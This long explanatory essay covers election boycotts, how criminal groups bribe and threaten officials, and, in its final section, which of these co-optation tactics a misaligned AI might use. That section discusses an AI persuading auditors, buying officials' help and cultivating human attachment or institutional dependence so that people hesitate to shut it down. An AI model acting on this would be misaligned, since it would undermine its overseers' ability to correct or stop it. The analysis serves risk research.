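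In *Election Boycotts and Regime Survival*, Ian Smith (2009) studied whether boycotts help to remove rulers. He followed 267 governments in 109 countries with partly competitive politics between 1981 and 2006, of which 133 lost power through elections. He counted only boycotts by most of the opposition. A ruler's risk of electoral defeat was 77% lower in the year of a boycott, as would be expected when his main opponents are not running. But rulers who had faced more boycotts relative to their time in office were more likely to lose later. Smith estimated that a ruler in his tenth year who had faced one boycott was about 21% more likely to lose that year than one who had faced none.

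A single boycott of a presidential election within ten years raised the incumbent's risk of defeat by about 42%, while a single boycott of a parliamentary election lowered it by about a third. Smith suggests that a party loses little by boycotting a presidential race it cannot win, especially if it keeps its seats in parliament. A party that leaves parliament loses its influence over the rules of the next election.

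Smith's article *Election Boycotts and Hybrid Regime Survival* (2014) concludes that boycotts speed up a regime's electoral defeat with little risk of destabilizing elections, but that the next regime is no more competitive. The evidence that the risk is low is weak, at least on the earlier study's figures. Only 42 governments in that study fell by means other than electoral defeat, such as coups, and the risk of such a fall in a boycott year could have been anywhere from less than half to more than ten times the usual level.

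A boycott can also keep the ruler from showing that he would have beaten his serious opponents and from learning where their voters live. In return, the opponents give up any chance of winning. Seki, in *Elections in Nondemocratic Settings*, studied 262 autocracies in 116 countries from 1946 to 2007 and found that elections made a regime more likely to collapse in the short term and less likely to in the long term. Both effects appeared only if serious opponents ran.

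### Who boycotts, and how that distorts the comparison

A party that expects a humiliating defeat can boycott to hide how few supporters it has. Small parties may also hope the ruler will pay them to come back. Such parties would have achieved little by running, so comparing them with parties that ran makes boycotts look worse than they are. This particularly affects Frankel's figures, which include parties as small as Pakistan's MQM, with 15 of 217 seats.

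Hatungimana and Wuthrich, however, find that major boycotts are more likely when the opposition is more popular than the regime. A popular opposition might eventually beat the ruler whether or not it boycotted, which would make boycotts look more effective than they are in a study like Smith's.

Boycotts can appear to fail or succeed because of which oppositions chose them, even if boycotting itself had no effect. Suppose weak oppositions have a 5% chance of taking power within ten years and strong ones a 35% chance, whether or not they boycott. If 20 of 25 boycotting oppositions are weak and five are strong, 11% would be expected to take power. If 20 are strong, 29% would.

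Parties also change their minds about boycotting as they learn more about the regime's strength. In *Participation and boycott in authoritarian elections*, Buttorff and Dion (2017) give the example of Jordan, where the Islamic Action Front boycotted in 1997 over an electoral law, then ran in 2003 although the law had not changed. Some parties may never have expected concessions. In *Beyond Abstention*, van Baalen, Bjarnesen and colleagues reviewed boycotts from 1945 to 2024 and argue that they can serve other purposes, such as protecting opposition leaders.

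### Venezuela from 2005 to 2025

The political scientist Laura Gamboa (2017) thinks an opposition should choose its tactics and goals together. In *Opposition at the Margins*, she distinguishes institutional tactics, such as elections, lawsuits and votes in parliament, from extra-institutional ones, such as strikes, boycotts and coups. Goals are moderate if the opposition wants to block a policy, and radical if it wants to remove an elected president before the term ends. Extra-institutional tactics with radical goals are the riskiest combination, because they give the president an excuse for repression and lose the opposition sympathy.

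Hugo Chávez's opponents tried a coup in 2002 and then a long oil strike. Both failed, and Chávez purged the army and the state oil company. By 2005 the opposition distrusted the electoral system, partly because officials were using the list of petition signers against the signers. That November, the electoral council agreed to remove fingerprint scanners that the opposition feared would reveal people's votes, but its main parties still withdrew from the assembly election. According to Gamboa, they hoped to discredit Chávez enough to force him to resign.

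Chávez's allies won every seat, though polls suggested that the opposition could have won about 30% of them if it had taken part. Government bills took an average of 37 days to pass between 2006 and 2010, down from 217 between 2000 and 2005. The new assembly filled the supreme court and electoral council with loyalists, and a referendum in 2009 abolished presidential term limits. With 30% of the seats, the opposition could probably have delayed these changes but not stopped them, since Chávez would still have had a two-thirds majority.

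Gamboa contrasts Venezuela with Colombia, where President Álvaro Uribe wanted a referendum that would let him run for a third term. His opponents in Congress used roll-call votes, procedural complaints and a minute's silence to delay the bill, which took from August 2008 to September 2009 to pass. Meanwhile they collected evidence of illegal funding, which helped the Constitutional Court strike down the law in 2010. Colombia's court was independent enough to defy a popular president, and Uribe obeyed it. The same tactics might not have worked as well for Venezuela's opposition.

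The Venezuelan opposition later returned to elections, and in December 2015 it won 112 of the assembly's 167 seats. But the supreme court, which Chávez's successor Nicolás Maduro controlled, blocked most of the assembly's work, so the seats gave the opposition much less power than they would have ten years earlier.

Most of Venezuela's opposition boycotted the 2018 presidential election. The following January, the speaker of the National Assembly, Juan Guaidó, declared himself interim president, and more than 50 governments eventually recognized him. Few boycotts have led to a stronger foreign reaction, but the army stayed loyal to President Nicolás Maduro and he kept power.

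LASA Forum's *Voting under Autocracy* describes how the rival camps of Venezuela's opposition had agreed by 2024 to try elections again. The authorities barred the opposition's most popular leader, María Corina Machado, so Edmundo González ran instead. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. But opposition volunteers had collected the tallies that voting machines print at each polling station. LaReau reports in *Lessons from Venezuela's democratic collapse* that tallies from more than 70% of stations put González 3.5 million votes ahead.

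The opposition could not have obtained this proof by boycotting, but the proof was not enough to remove Maduro, whose security forces arrested about 2,000 people. Gamboa told LaReau that combining institutional and non-institutional tactics would probably be more powerful.

Venezuela's opposition split again over the regional and legislative elections of May 2025. Henrique Capriles, a former presidential candidate, urged people to vote, while Machado asked them to abstain. Supporters of voting saw it as a step towards rebuilding democratic institutions, according to USIP's *Venezuelans' Voting Dilemma*. City St George's, a London university, reports that Machado's camp accused them of cooperating with the regime. The government claimed 23 of the 24 governorships. US forces seized Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, replaced him.

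### Bangladesh's boycotts

Hasina had once used a boycott successfully herself. In February 1996 her party, the Awami League, refused to take part in an election under the BNP's Khaleda Zia and helped shut down the country with strikes. Zia's party won 205 of 207 seats, but the strikes continued until she agreed to another election under a neutral caretaker government. The Awami League ran in that one and won.

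In Bangladesh, Hasina's government abolished the caretaker system in 2011. Richards (2014) gives this as a reason the BNP boycotted the 2014 election, along with the exclusion of its Islamist ally, Jamaat-e-Islami. Alim (2016) reports that 154 of the 300 seats had only one candidate. The BNP also called strikes, but this time the government survived them and served a full term.

Taking part in 2018 worked no better for the BNP, which won only a handful of seats amid widespread reports of ballot stuffing. It boycotted again in January 2024. According to an Atlantic Council article defending that election, 27 of 44 registered parties and nearly 1,900 independents ran, and official turnout was 41.8%. But many of the independents were Awami League members, whom their party had encouraged to run so that the race would look competitive.

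Hasina lost power seven months later. In July 2024 students began protesting against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of independence fighters. UN investigators estimate that as many as 1,400 people died, most of them shot by the security forces. The army became unwilling to fire on the crowds, and on 5 August she fled to India.

The boycott may have helped bring down Sheikh Hasina's government by leaving it without a convincing mandate. But she had ruled for ten years after the 2014 boycott, and students, not the BNP, started the uprising. The BNP still benefited, winning the February 2026 election, from which the authorities had excluded her party, the Awami League.

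### Tanzania in 2025

Tanzania's main opposition party, CHADEMA, said the October 2025 election should not go ahead without reforms. In April the authorities charged its leader, Tundu Lissu, with treason, and the electoral commission disqualified the party after it refused to sign a code of conduct. Some of its politicians moved to a smaller party and ran. Another opposition party, ACT-Wazalendo, wanted to compete for the presidency, but the authorities barred its nominee, Luhaga Mpina (Amakoh 2025, *How authoritarians win elections without stealing votes*), so the ballot had no leading challenger from either party.

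*Five lessons from Africa's 2025 elections* (Amakoh, 2026) argues that a ruler who controls the ballot can win an election that looks orderly. In Tanzania, however, protests broke out on election day, 29 October 2025, and the government shut down the internet and imposed a curfew in Dar es Salaam, the largest city. Security forces fired on protesters, and the UN human rights office said reports pointed to hundreds of deaths. The electoral commission gave President Samia Suluhu Hassan almost 98% of the vote. African Union observers said the election had not met the union's democratic standards, but she took office on 3 November, and prosecutors charged hundreds of people with treason.

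### When each choice has worked

Taking part in elections has achieved the most where courts and parliament could still restrain the ruler, as in Colombia. In *How Oppositions Fight Back*, Gamboa adds that moderate tactics depend on strong support for democracy at home and abroad, and cites El Salvador under Nayib Bukele, where democracy declined rapidly without it.

Boycotts have worked best for parties that could already organize mass protests. In Peru in 2000, Alejandro Toledo withdrew from a runoff against President Alberto Fujimori and led mass protests, while the Organization of American States refused to validate the result. Fujimori resigned within six months, amid a corruption scandal. After Thailand's opposition boycotted the 2006 election, protests led Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra to step aside and the courts annulled the election, but the army seized power five months later.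 In both countries, the protests may have mattered more than the boycotts.

A boycott can also succeed without protests if the law requires a minimum turnout. In 2003 Uribe's opponents asked Colombians to stay away from a referendum that included changes to Congress. Most of the questions won a majority, but only two received enough votes to pass.

Threatening to boycott an election can be more useful to an opposition than boycotting it, if the ruler needs his opponents to run. In 1998, four Cambodian parties threatened a boycott. Hun Sen wanted international lenders to restore their loans, so he let Prince Norodom Ranariddh, whom he had ousted the year before, return and compete. In Albania in 1997, the Socialists used the same threat to win changes to the election law, then ran and defeated President Sali Berisha's party. They had unusual leverage because Berisha's government had just lost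 control of much of the country in an armed uprising.

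## How criminal and insurgent groups win over officials

Opposition parties hope to govern eventually, whether they run in elections or boycott them. Most mafias and drug cartels don't aim to govern. They want a judge to drop a case, a mayor to award a contract or a legislature to soften a law. They can injure people, but they can't issue court rulings or spend public money, so they have to work through officials. Rebel groups often need the same favours while they fight.

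### Combining bribes with threats

Colombian drug traffickers became known for asking officials *plata o plomo?*, "silver or lead?", meaning a bribe or a bullet. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) model this offer mathematically in *Plata o Plomo?*. A group wants a favour from an official, but granting it has drawbacks for him, such as a bad conscience or the risk of getting caught. He gives in if the bribe and the harm he avoids are together enough to make up for these drawbacks. A bigger threat therefore lets the group offer a smaller bribe. But some officials will not or cannot accept, and the group then has to spend resources carrying out its threat.

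Suppose an official earns 50 and granting the favour would cost him 20. Suppose also that four in five officials are open to a deal, and that punishing one who refuses costs the group 15.

| | Bribe only | Bribe plus a threat of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe needed | 20 | 8 |
| Official's payoff if he accepts | 50 + 20 − 20 = 50 | 50 + 8 − 20 = 38 |
| Official's payoff if he refuses | 50 | 50 − 12 = 38 |
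| Group's average cost | 80% of 20 = 16 | 80% of 8, plus 20% of 15 = 9.4 |

With the threat, the official ends up with 38 whatever he does. Someone who could earn 45 in business would take the job if groups could only offer bribes, but stays out of public life when they can also make threats. Dal Bó and his co-authors conclude that threats lower the quality of officials, though in their model bribes alone do not.

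Threats also make corruption more common. If the favour is worth 15 to the group and four in five officials will grant it, the group gains 12 on average. It would not be worth spending 16 on bribes to get this, but it would be worth spending 9.4 on bribes and threats. Small bribes are therefore weak evidence that a country has little corruption, because frightened officials accept less money.

Besides physical violence, the harm that Dal Bó and colleagues consider includes lawsuits and smear campaigns in the press, which a group without gunmen can use.

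Pulejo and Querubín (2023) find in *Plata y Plomo* that better-paid politicians are more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, but that criminal groups use more violence against them. This fits the model if officials lose their salaries when they are caught, because a higher salary then raises the bribe needed to win them over and makes threats more attractive to the groups.

Violence without bribes can drive officials from office, but it does not replace them with cooperative ones. In June 2002 the FARC, Colombia's largest guerrilla group, demanded that 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors resign. Within two months two mayors were dead and 222 of the 463 had resigned. The guerrillas had removed opponents, but they still needed someone in office to sign contracts or direct the local police if they wanted those favours.

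### Killings before Italian elections

The Sicilian Mafia has used murder to influence who wins office and what they do there. *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics* (Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti, 2018) examines the dates of its killings from 1945 to 2013. The Mafia killed an average of 0.7 politicians, party workers and trade unionists a year, and about 0.9 more than usual in the year before a national election. Killings of business owners, police officers and magistrates did not clearly rise before elections. Local conditions in Sicily do not determine when Italy votes, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

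The Sicilian estimate rests on only about 50 political killings, but longer records support it. Between 1887 and 2012, homicide rates rose before national elections in the regions with the oldest criminal organizations (Sicily, Calabria and Campania) by about 1.5 per 100,000 people more than elsewhere in Italy. This did not happen under the Fascist dictatorship, when elections were meaningless. Under proportional representation after the Second World War, the increase was larger when the national race was closer.

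The Mafia mostly opposed the Left. Each political killing in a municipality in the year before an election reduced the Left's vote share there by about 2.4 percentage points. Some of the loss may have come from losing a good campaigner rather than from fear. But the Left also seems to have lost votes in neighbouring municipalities, where its campaigners were still alive.

A massacre of left-wing activists at Portella della Ginestra on 1 May 1947 had a similar effect. At the next election, the Left lost more votes in places closer to the site, although distance from it had made no difference to the Left's vote shortly before the massacre.

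Alesina and colleagues also searched about 300,000 pages of parliamentary debates for mentions of the Mafia by members elected in Sicily. Members talked about the Mafia more after most Mafia killings in an election period but less after political killings, with the largest drop on the Left. The violence had apparently silenced politicians whom the Mafia had not attacked. But speeches are only a rough measure of efforts against the Mafia, since a frightened member could still vote for tougher laws.

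Some evidence also supports the prediction that threats keep capable people out of politics. Alesina and his co-authors cite several studies which find that politicians in areas under criminal control had lower earning potential outside politics than politicians elsewhere in Italy.

### The Mafia's votes and the politicians' contracts

Many politicians willingly made deals with the Mafia because it could deliver votes. The Christian Democrats led nearly every Italian government from 1946 to 1992, with the Communists as their main rivals. Seats depended on each party's national vote, so a vote in Sicily could replace one lost in Milan. In *Mafia in the ballot box*, De Feo and De Luca (2017) reasoned that Mafia votes would be worth more to the Christian Democrats when the Communists were catching up elsewhere.

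One study compared 80 Sicilian municipalities that the military police had identified as Mafia strongholds with the island's other 290, over 12 elections. When the Christian Democrats' lead outside Sicily shrank, their share of the vote rose in the strongholds relative to the rest of the island. By the simplest estimate, the largest fall in that lead, about 17 percentage points, was associated with a relative gain of 3.5 points in the strongholds.

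The Mafia may have grown strongest where the Christian Democrats were weak, which would hide part of its effect. De Feo and De Luca therefore used a police inspector's 1900 map of the Mafia, drawn decades before the party existed, to predict where the Mafia would later be strong. This raised the estimate to 13 points. The higher figure is right only if nothing else made the places on the old map respond differently to the rise of Communism, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

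In return, the Mafia seems to have received building work. As the national race tightened, construction's share of employment grew by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points more in the strongholds for the same 17-point change, a substantial increase given an average share of 12%. A former mafioso, Leonardo Messina, told a parliamentary committee that public contracts were "the ultimate goal". But the difference disappears when De Feo and De Luca compare each stronghold with its immediate neighbours. They suggest that building firms also hired people from nearby towns. This is plausible, but it is less certain that the Mafia received building work than that it delivered votes.

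Fear of violence helped the Mafia control how people voted, including people who owed it nothing. Those votes gave politicians a reason to cooperate that threats alone would not have. The money in this exchange came from public contracts, so the state was in effect paying the Mafia.

### Colombia's paramilitaries

Landowners and drug traffickers in Colombia backed right-wing paramilitaries against left-wing guerrillas. Most of these groups joined a national federation, the AUC, in 1997. In 2001 its leaders and a group of politicians signed a secret pact to "refound" the country. In other pacts, candidates promised paramilitaries government posts, public contracts or a share of municipal budgets in return for their support.

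The paramilitaries got votes mainly by force and fraud. In San Onofre, according to a local witness, a commander put the councillors' names in a bag, drew two and said he would kill them if his candidate lost. Elsewhere, paramilitaries took people's identity cards and voted in their place, or kept people at home and stuffed the ballot boxes.

*The Monopoly of Violence*, by Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, compares the quarter of municipalities with the most paramilitary attacks with the rest, before and after the 2001 pact. After the pact, the Senate vote share of parties other than the Left and the two traditional parties rose by about 16 percentage points more in the high-attack municipalities. Many of these other parties had paramilitary links. The difference falls to about 12 points in 2002 and 8 in 2006 after adjusting for poverty, geography and earlier political leanings. Before the pact,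 the two groups of municipalities showed no clear difference in trend.

Acemoglu and his co-authors are cautious about cause and effect because voters in these areas might have come to like the paramilitaries for fighting the guerrillas. But popularity alone does not easily explain why senators who had won more of their votes in paramilitary areas were more likely to be arrested later for illegal links with the groups, and more likely to have supported lenient terms for paramilitaries who disarmed.

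Guerrilla attacks had no consistent effect on voting, even for left-wing parties. Violence alone was evidently not enough to win influence in parliament; the paramilitaries also had candidates willing to deal with them.

An official can benefit from an armed group without making a deal with it. The paramilitaries preferred President Álvaro Uribe's policies, and in 2006 his gain in vote share over the 1998 winner was 6 to 11 percentage points larger in their areas than elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues found no direct evidence of an agreement, and Uribe extradited 14 paramilitary leaders to the United States. But a president who gains votes because an armed group controls an area has less reason to send troops to end that control.

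### Mexico after the PRI lost its monopoly

Protection arrangements between criminal groups and officials depend on particular officials staying in office. In *Votes, Drugs, and Violence* (2020), Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley argue that police and prosecutors in Mexican states governed by the PRI had long protected drug cartels. When opposition parties began to win governorships, the new governors replaced many of these officials. The cartels could no longer count on protection, so they built private armies to defend themselves and then used them to invade their rivals' territory.

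*Empirical Essays on Clientelism, Favouritism and Cartel Violence* (Sanchez Andalco, 2023) also traces the later drug war to turf wars in the 1990s and treats the PRI's decline as a crucial event. If this account is right, bribes had bought the cartels some peace as well as immunity, and removing corrupt officials without finding another way to keep that peace made violence worse.

Trejo and Ley also blame partisan conflict for the government's weak response after President Felipe Calderón sent the army against the cartels in 2006. They argue that his conservative government worked closely with governors from its own party but gave less help to states governed by the Left. Cartels then attacked mayors and candidates who had little protection, and used the attacks to gain control of local governments.

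Divisions between neighbouring towns seem to have mattered too. About 2,000 Mexican municipalities had their own police force, so a criminal could escape pursuit by crossing a street. In *Party politics, inter-jurisdictional cooperation and law enforcement*, Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Gutierrez compared towns where the party governing most neighbouring towns narrowly won municipal elections between 2000 and 2012 with towns where it narrowly lost.

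A narrow win made a town about 38 percentage points more likely to have a formal agreement on matters such as policing, water or waste with neighbours governed by the same party. It also reduced the homicide rate by about 24%, or 15 deaths per 100,000 people. The fall was larger when more neighbours shared the mayor's party, and it did not depend on which party that was.

Better policing is the most natural explanation for the drop in killings, but corruption might also explain it. A cartel that had bribed one party's mayors across a whole area might have had fewer rivals to fight. Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues measured cooperation and homicides, not bribery, so their results cannot fully rule this out.

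Cooperation with the national government had the opposite effect. In an earlier study, the economist Melissa Dell found more drug-related killings where mayors belonged to the president's party. Federal forces concentrated on capturing cartel leaders, which could set off fights over who would replace them. Cooperation between local police forces may have done more to prevent crime.

### What Montesinos paid in Peru

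Criminal groups rarely keep records of what they pay officials, but Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, kept receipts, signed contracts and videotapes. Unlike the Mafia, he worked inside the state, so he had public money to spend and could offer court rulings and senior posts. His records still show what it cost to win over different kinds of people. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses them to estimate his payments between 1998 and 2000.

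| Recipients | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest recipients | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess because payments to 26 of them are missing from the records.

McMillan and Zoido infer from the size of Montesinos's bribes that television was the strongest check on the government. He needed only a majority in Congress, so if one legislator asked for too much he could buy another. But any television channel with a large audience could expose him by itself, so he had to bribe every one of these channels. The size of the bribes also reflects how rich the recipients already were, since a payment that doubled a judge's income would have meant little to the owner of a television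 company.

Fear may also have reduced the size of some bribes. In 1997 the government stripped Channel 2's owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his Peruvian citizenship after the channel reported on abuses by the intelligence service. He lost control of the channel to minority shareholders, who then worked with Montesinos. Under their contract, Montesinos paid $500,000 a month for control that included the right to review each day's news before it aired.

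No court would enforce an agreement to take bribes, so Montesinos paid in monthly instalments and filmed people taking his money. The tapes let him ruin anyone who betrayed him, but they were also evidence against him. He had not bribed Channel N, a cable news channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 it broadcast a tape of him paying an opposition legislator, Alberto Kouri, to join the government's side. Other channels soon showed it too.

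Fujimori's government collapsed within about two months. He fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and more than 1,400 people in Montesinos's network later faced criminal charges. Channel N helped bring down the government, but so did whoever leaked the tape and the mass protests that had already followed Fujimori's disputed re-election. Money had kept the larger channels quiet through those protests, and Channel N, though small, was enough to end their silence.

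### What has broken these arrangements

Testimony from insiders badly damaged the Sicilian Mafia. Several important mafiosi gave evidence that helped prosecutors at the Maxi Trial in Palermo, which ended in December 1987 with 342 convictions. Italy's highest court largely upheld the verdicts in January 1992. Later that year the Mafia murdered Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, two magistrates who had led the fight against it.

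Italy set up a formal witness protection programme only in 1991, so it cannot explain the original convictions. Such a programme does help counter the group's threats, because witnesses have less to fear if they can move their families somewhere safe. The murders of Falcone and Borsellino suggest that judges and prosecutors need protection too, especially when bribes no longer work.

Italy's national government can also dismiss a local council that criminals have infiltrated. When Alesina and his co-authors did their research, it had dissolved councils 104 times in Campania, 93 in Calabria and 70 in Sicily. These figures show how widespread the problem was, but they don't measure how well dismissal worked. Dismissed officials immediately stop being useful to the criminals, who can still approach their successors.

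In Colombia, the Supreme Court led the investigations into politicians with paramilitary links. The 1991 constitution had made it hard for politicians to control who sat on the higher courts. In 2006, officials obtained a paramilitary commander's computer containing details of murders and political contacts. Journalists and researchers also drew attention to strange voting patterns. By May 2009, 39 members of Congress were under investigation, another 36 were in detention and courts had found 11 guilty, together nearly a third of the legislature. Prosecuting the politicians did not remove the threat of violence, because new armed bands appeared after the paramilitaries disarmed.

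The case for giving officials immunity from prosecution also depends on whether courts are independent. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, immunity can reduce corruption where courts are weak, because a group cannot threaten an honest official with false charges. Where courts are reliable, immunity mainly protects officials who have taken bribes. Until 1993, Italian prosecutors needed parliament's permission to prosecute a member, which gave politicians with Mafia ties a say in whether their colleagues faced trial.

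## Which of these tactics an AI without coercive force could use

Criminal groups win favours from officials without holding office, and some researchers worry that a misaligned AI system, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, could do the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that such a system might simply persuade people to leave it running. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, mention the related danger that it could sway its auditors.

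An online essay, *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, describes an AI that cannot seize power directly and builds broad human support instead. The essay calls its argument "very uncertain". It assumes that AI will understand people well for a long time before it can overpower them, and that one system will be far ahead of the rest. Researchers also disagree about how likely misaligned aims are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

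An AI without coercive force cannot arrest, injure, confiscate or ban, and nobody who can do these things takes its orders. If a police chief obeyed it, the AI would have coercive force.

### What each tactic requires

The table compares the tactics of rulers and criminal groups by what each tactic requires. "Helps" marks something that is not essential but lets a tactic work with fewer resources or less risk.

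| Tactic | Something to give | Power to withhold it | Power to punish | Control over who takes part | Knowledge of who complied | Believable promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats in parliament | Yes | Yes | Helps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licensing some parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Funding loyal districts | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cabinet posts | Yes | Yes | Helps | Yes | Helps | Yes |
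| Exemplary punishment | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Official associations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helps |
| Bribing officials | Yes | Yes | Helps | No | Yes | Yes |

An AI without coercive force cannot jail anyone or decide who may run for office or register a charity, so it cannot license parties, punish a tycoon to deter others or supervise a church. It also has no legislative seats or ministries to give. The only tactics it could use are rewarding supporters and buying officials' help.

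Having something to give is the easiest requirement to meet. Officials may value information or a useful service as much as money, and a reward need not be expensive. For example, much of the value to a company of a seat in China's National People's Congress seems to come from reputation.

A threat to withhold a benefit is stronger when the recipient has worse alternatives. Suppose an AI service is worth 100 a year to a ministry, and whoever controls the service threatens to cut the ministry off unless it grants a favour that would cost it 30. If the ministry can switch to a rival service worth 85, at a cost of 5, it would lose only 20 by being cut off, so it refuses. If there is no rival but its staff can still do the work to a standard worth 60, it would lose 40, so it agrees. If it has also dismissed those staff, it would lose all 100 and might agree to any favour that cost it less than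 that. However, the company that runs an AI service normally decides who gets it, so this power belongs to the company unless the AI can act against the company's wishes.

Finding out who complied is fairly easy with officials, since rulings and parliamentary votes are often public, but harder with voters, whose ballots are secret. AI makes it cheaper to watch people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems for surveillance and policing, including facial-recognition vans in Britain. Governments are in the best position to act on what such systems find because they can arrest people, which an AI without coercive force cannot do.

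Knowing a lot about someone may not make them much easier to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study that found messages tailored to a person's psychology significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small gains.

Believable promises are the hardest requirement for an AI to meet. Svolik argues that allies can hold a dictator to his word only while they can still remove him. People who can switch off an AI have similar power over it, so they might reasonably expect it to keep providing a service next month. But they could not enforce a promise about how it would treat them once they could no longer switch it off. Its makers might also replace it before then.

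### Why the tactics might carry over

An AI would not need a state's powers if officials used those powers on its behalf. Politicians who wanted the Sicilian Mafia's votes, for example, could award public contracts, which the Mafia could not do itself. Even without a deal, an official who benefits from a group has less reason to act against it, as with Álvaro Uribe and Colombia's paramilitaries. A politician whose career benefited from an AI system would likewise have a reason to protect it.

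Institutions may also come to depend on AI without any AI seeking their support. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. Wages and other pay have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. If AI does most of the work, people lose income and much of their ability to influence institutions through spending and strikes.

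A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Oil and mineral wealth is a rough precedent, since Gandhi and Przeworski found that mineral exporters allowed fewer parties into parliament. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up the change, because companies that insist on close human oversight may fall behind those that don't. The companies that profit could then spend money to influence the rules.

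This argument explains how a ministry could come to depend completely on an AI service. It gives weaker support to the idea that an AI would use that dependence to win favours, because it does not require AI systems to seek power.

### Why they might not

The evidence from Peru, Sicily and Colombia is about people who had state power or used violence. Ordinary companies win favours without force, through lobbying and campaign donations, but courts can enforce the law against them.

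Without threats, officials are also more expensive to bribe, as in Dal Bó and colleagues' model. A ruler can jail a co-opted opponent who changes his mind. An AI could stop helping him, but it could not prevent him from going to the police. It might be able to damage his reputation, but he could defend himself in public or in court.

Humans also keep control of the law and the police, and can shut AI systems down. Officials who helped a misaligned AI would risk prison, and the AI could not protect them. This is a strong objection as long as people are willing to use these powers. An institution that could no longer work without an AI system, or a public that had become fond of it, might hesitate to switch it off.

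### What dependence on people means for an AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organization Forethought, points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, as Romania's army did in 1989. Forethought is mainly concerned about human leaders. A president who replaced his soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need to win anyone's support.

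An AI without coercive force depends on people even more than a dictator does, because they supply its electricity, repair its computers and decide whether to keep running it. These people can therefore stop it, so a misaligned AI would have a reason to win over them in particular, just as a dictator concentrates on his generals.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) analyses this dependence with a theoretical model. If people restore well-behaved AI systems after failures more readily than badly behaved ones, good behaviour works as insurance for the AI. This insurance is worth less if AI systems can restore themselves, or if they become so numerous that people can help only a few of them.

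Competition between AIs might still protect people if they could no longer punish an AI. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers increasingly dangerous situations. In the first, people can credibly punish an AI far more capable than they are. In the next, it is too strong to punish but has to compete with other AIs for what people produce. In later situations it has no rivals, and in the worst case it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future.

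Both papers are theoretical, so they cannot show how actual AI systems would behave. But they suggest that replacing soldiers, officials and technicians with AI would weaken a check on AI as well as on dictators.

### How persuasive AI is

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people in Britain rate a policy on a 100-point scale, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and rate it again. Elite debaters who had researched the policies in advance moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters had received extra coaching, the AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. AI seems to persuade largely through the number of factual claims it makes, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

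An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), found no clear overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Its results varied widely between settings, and AI may be especially persuasive in live conversations like those in the 2026 experiments.

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI that needed an official's help for years might therefore have to persuade the official repeatedly.

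*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with an AI increased the share of people in Britain who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect came mainly from people who already supported the cause. These results suggest that AI could help to mobilize sympathizers, but signing a petition takes little effort and carries little risk, whereas an official who grants an illegal favour risks his job and his freedom.

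In both sets of experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbots argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

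Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment, these effects were equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The effect of the hidden persuasion could easily be due to chance.

The difference is partly because 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But even if the effect of hidden persuasion came entirely from the other 60%, it would average only about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks were apparently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

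The experiment covered one policy, and its participants had no special power over AI. It does not show how an auditor or minister would respond to an assistant they consulted about their work all day, with relevant subjects coming up constantly.

### Attachment to particular models

People may also defend an AI system because they are attached to it. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought the old model back as an option.

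*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found expressions of attachment in 78% of 74 Japanese posts about the change and 38% of 76 English ones. These figures cover only people who chose to post, and Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts.

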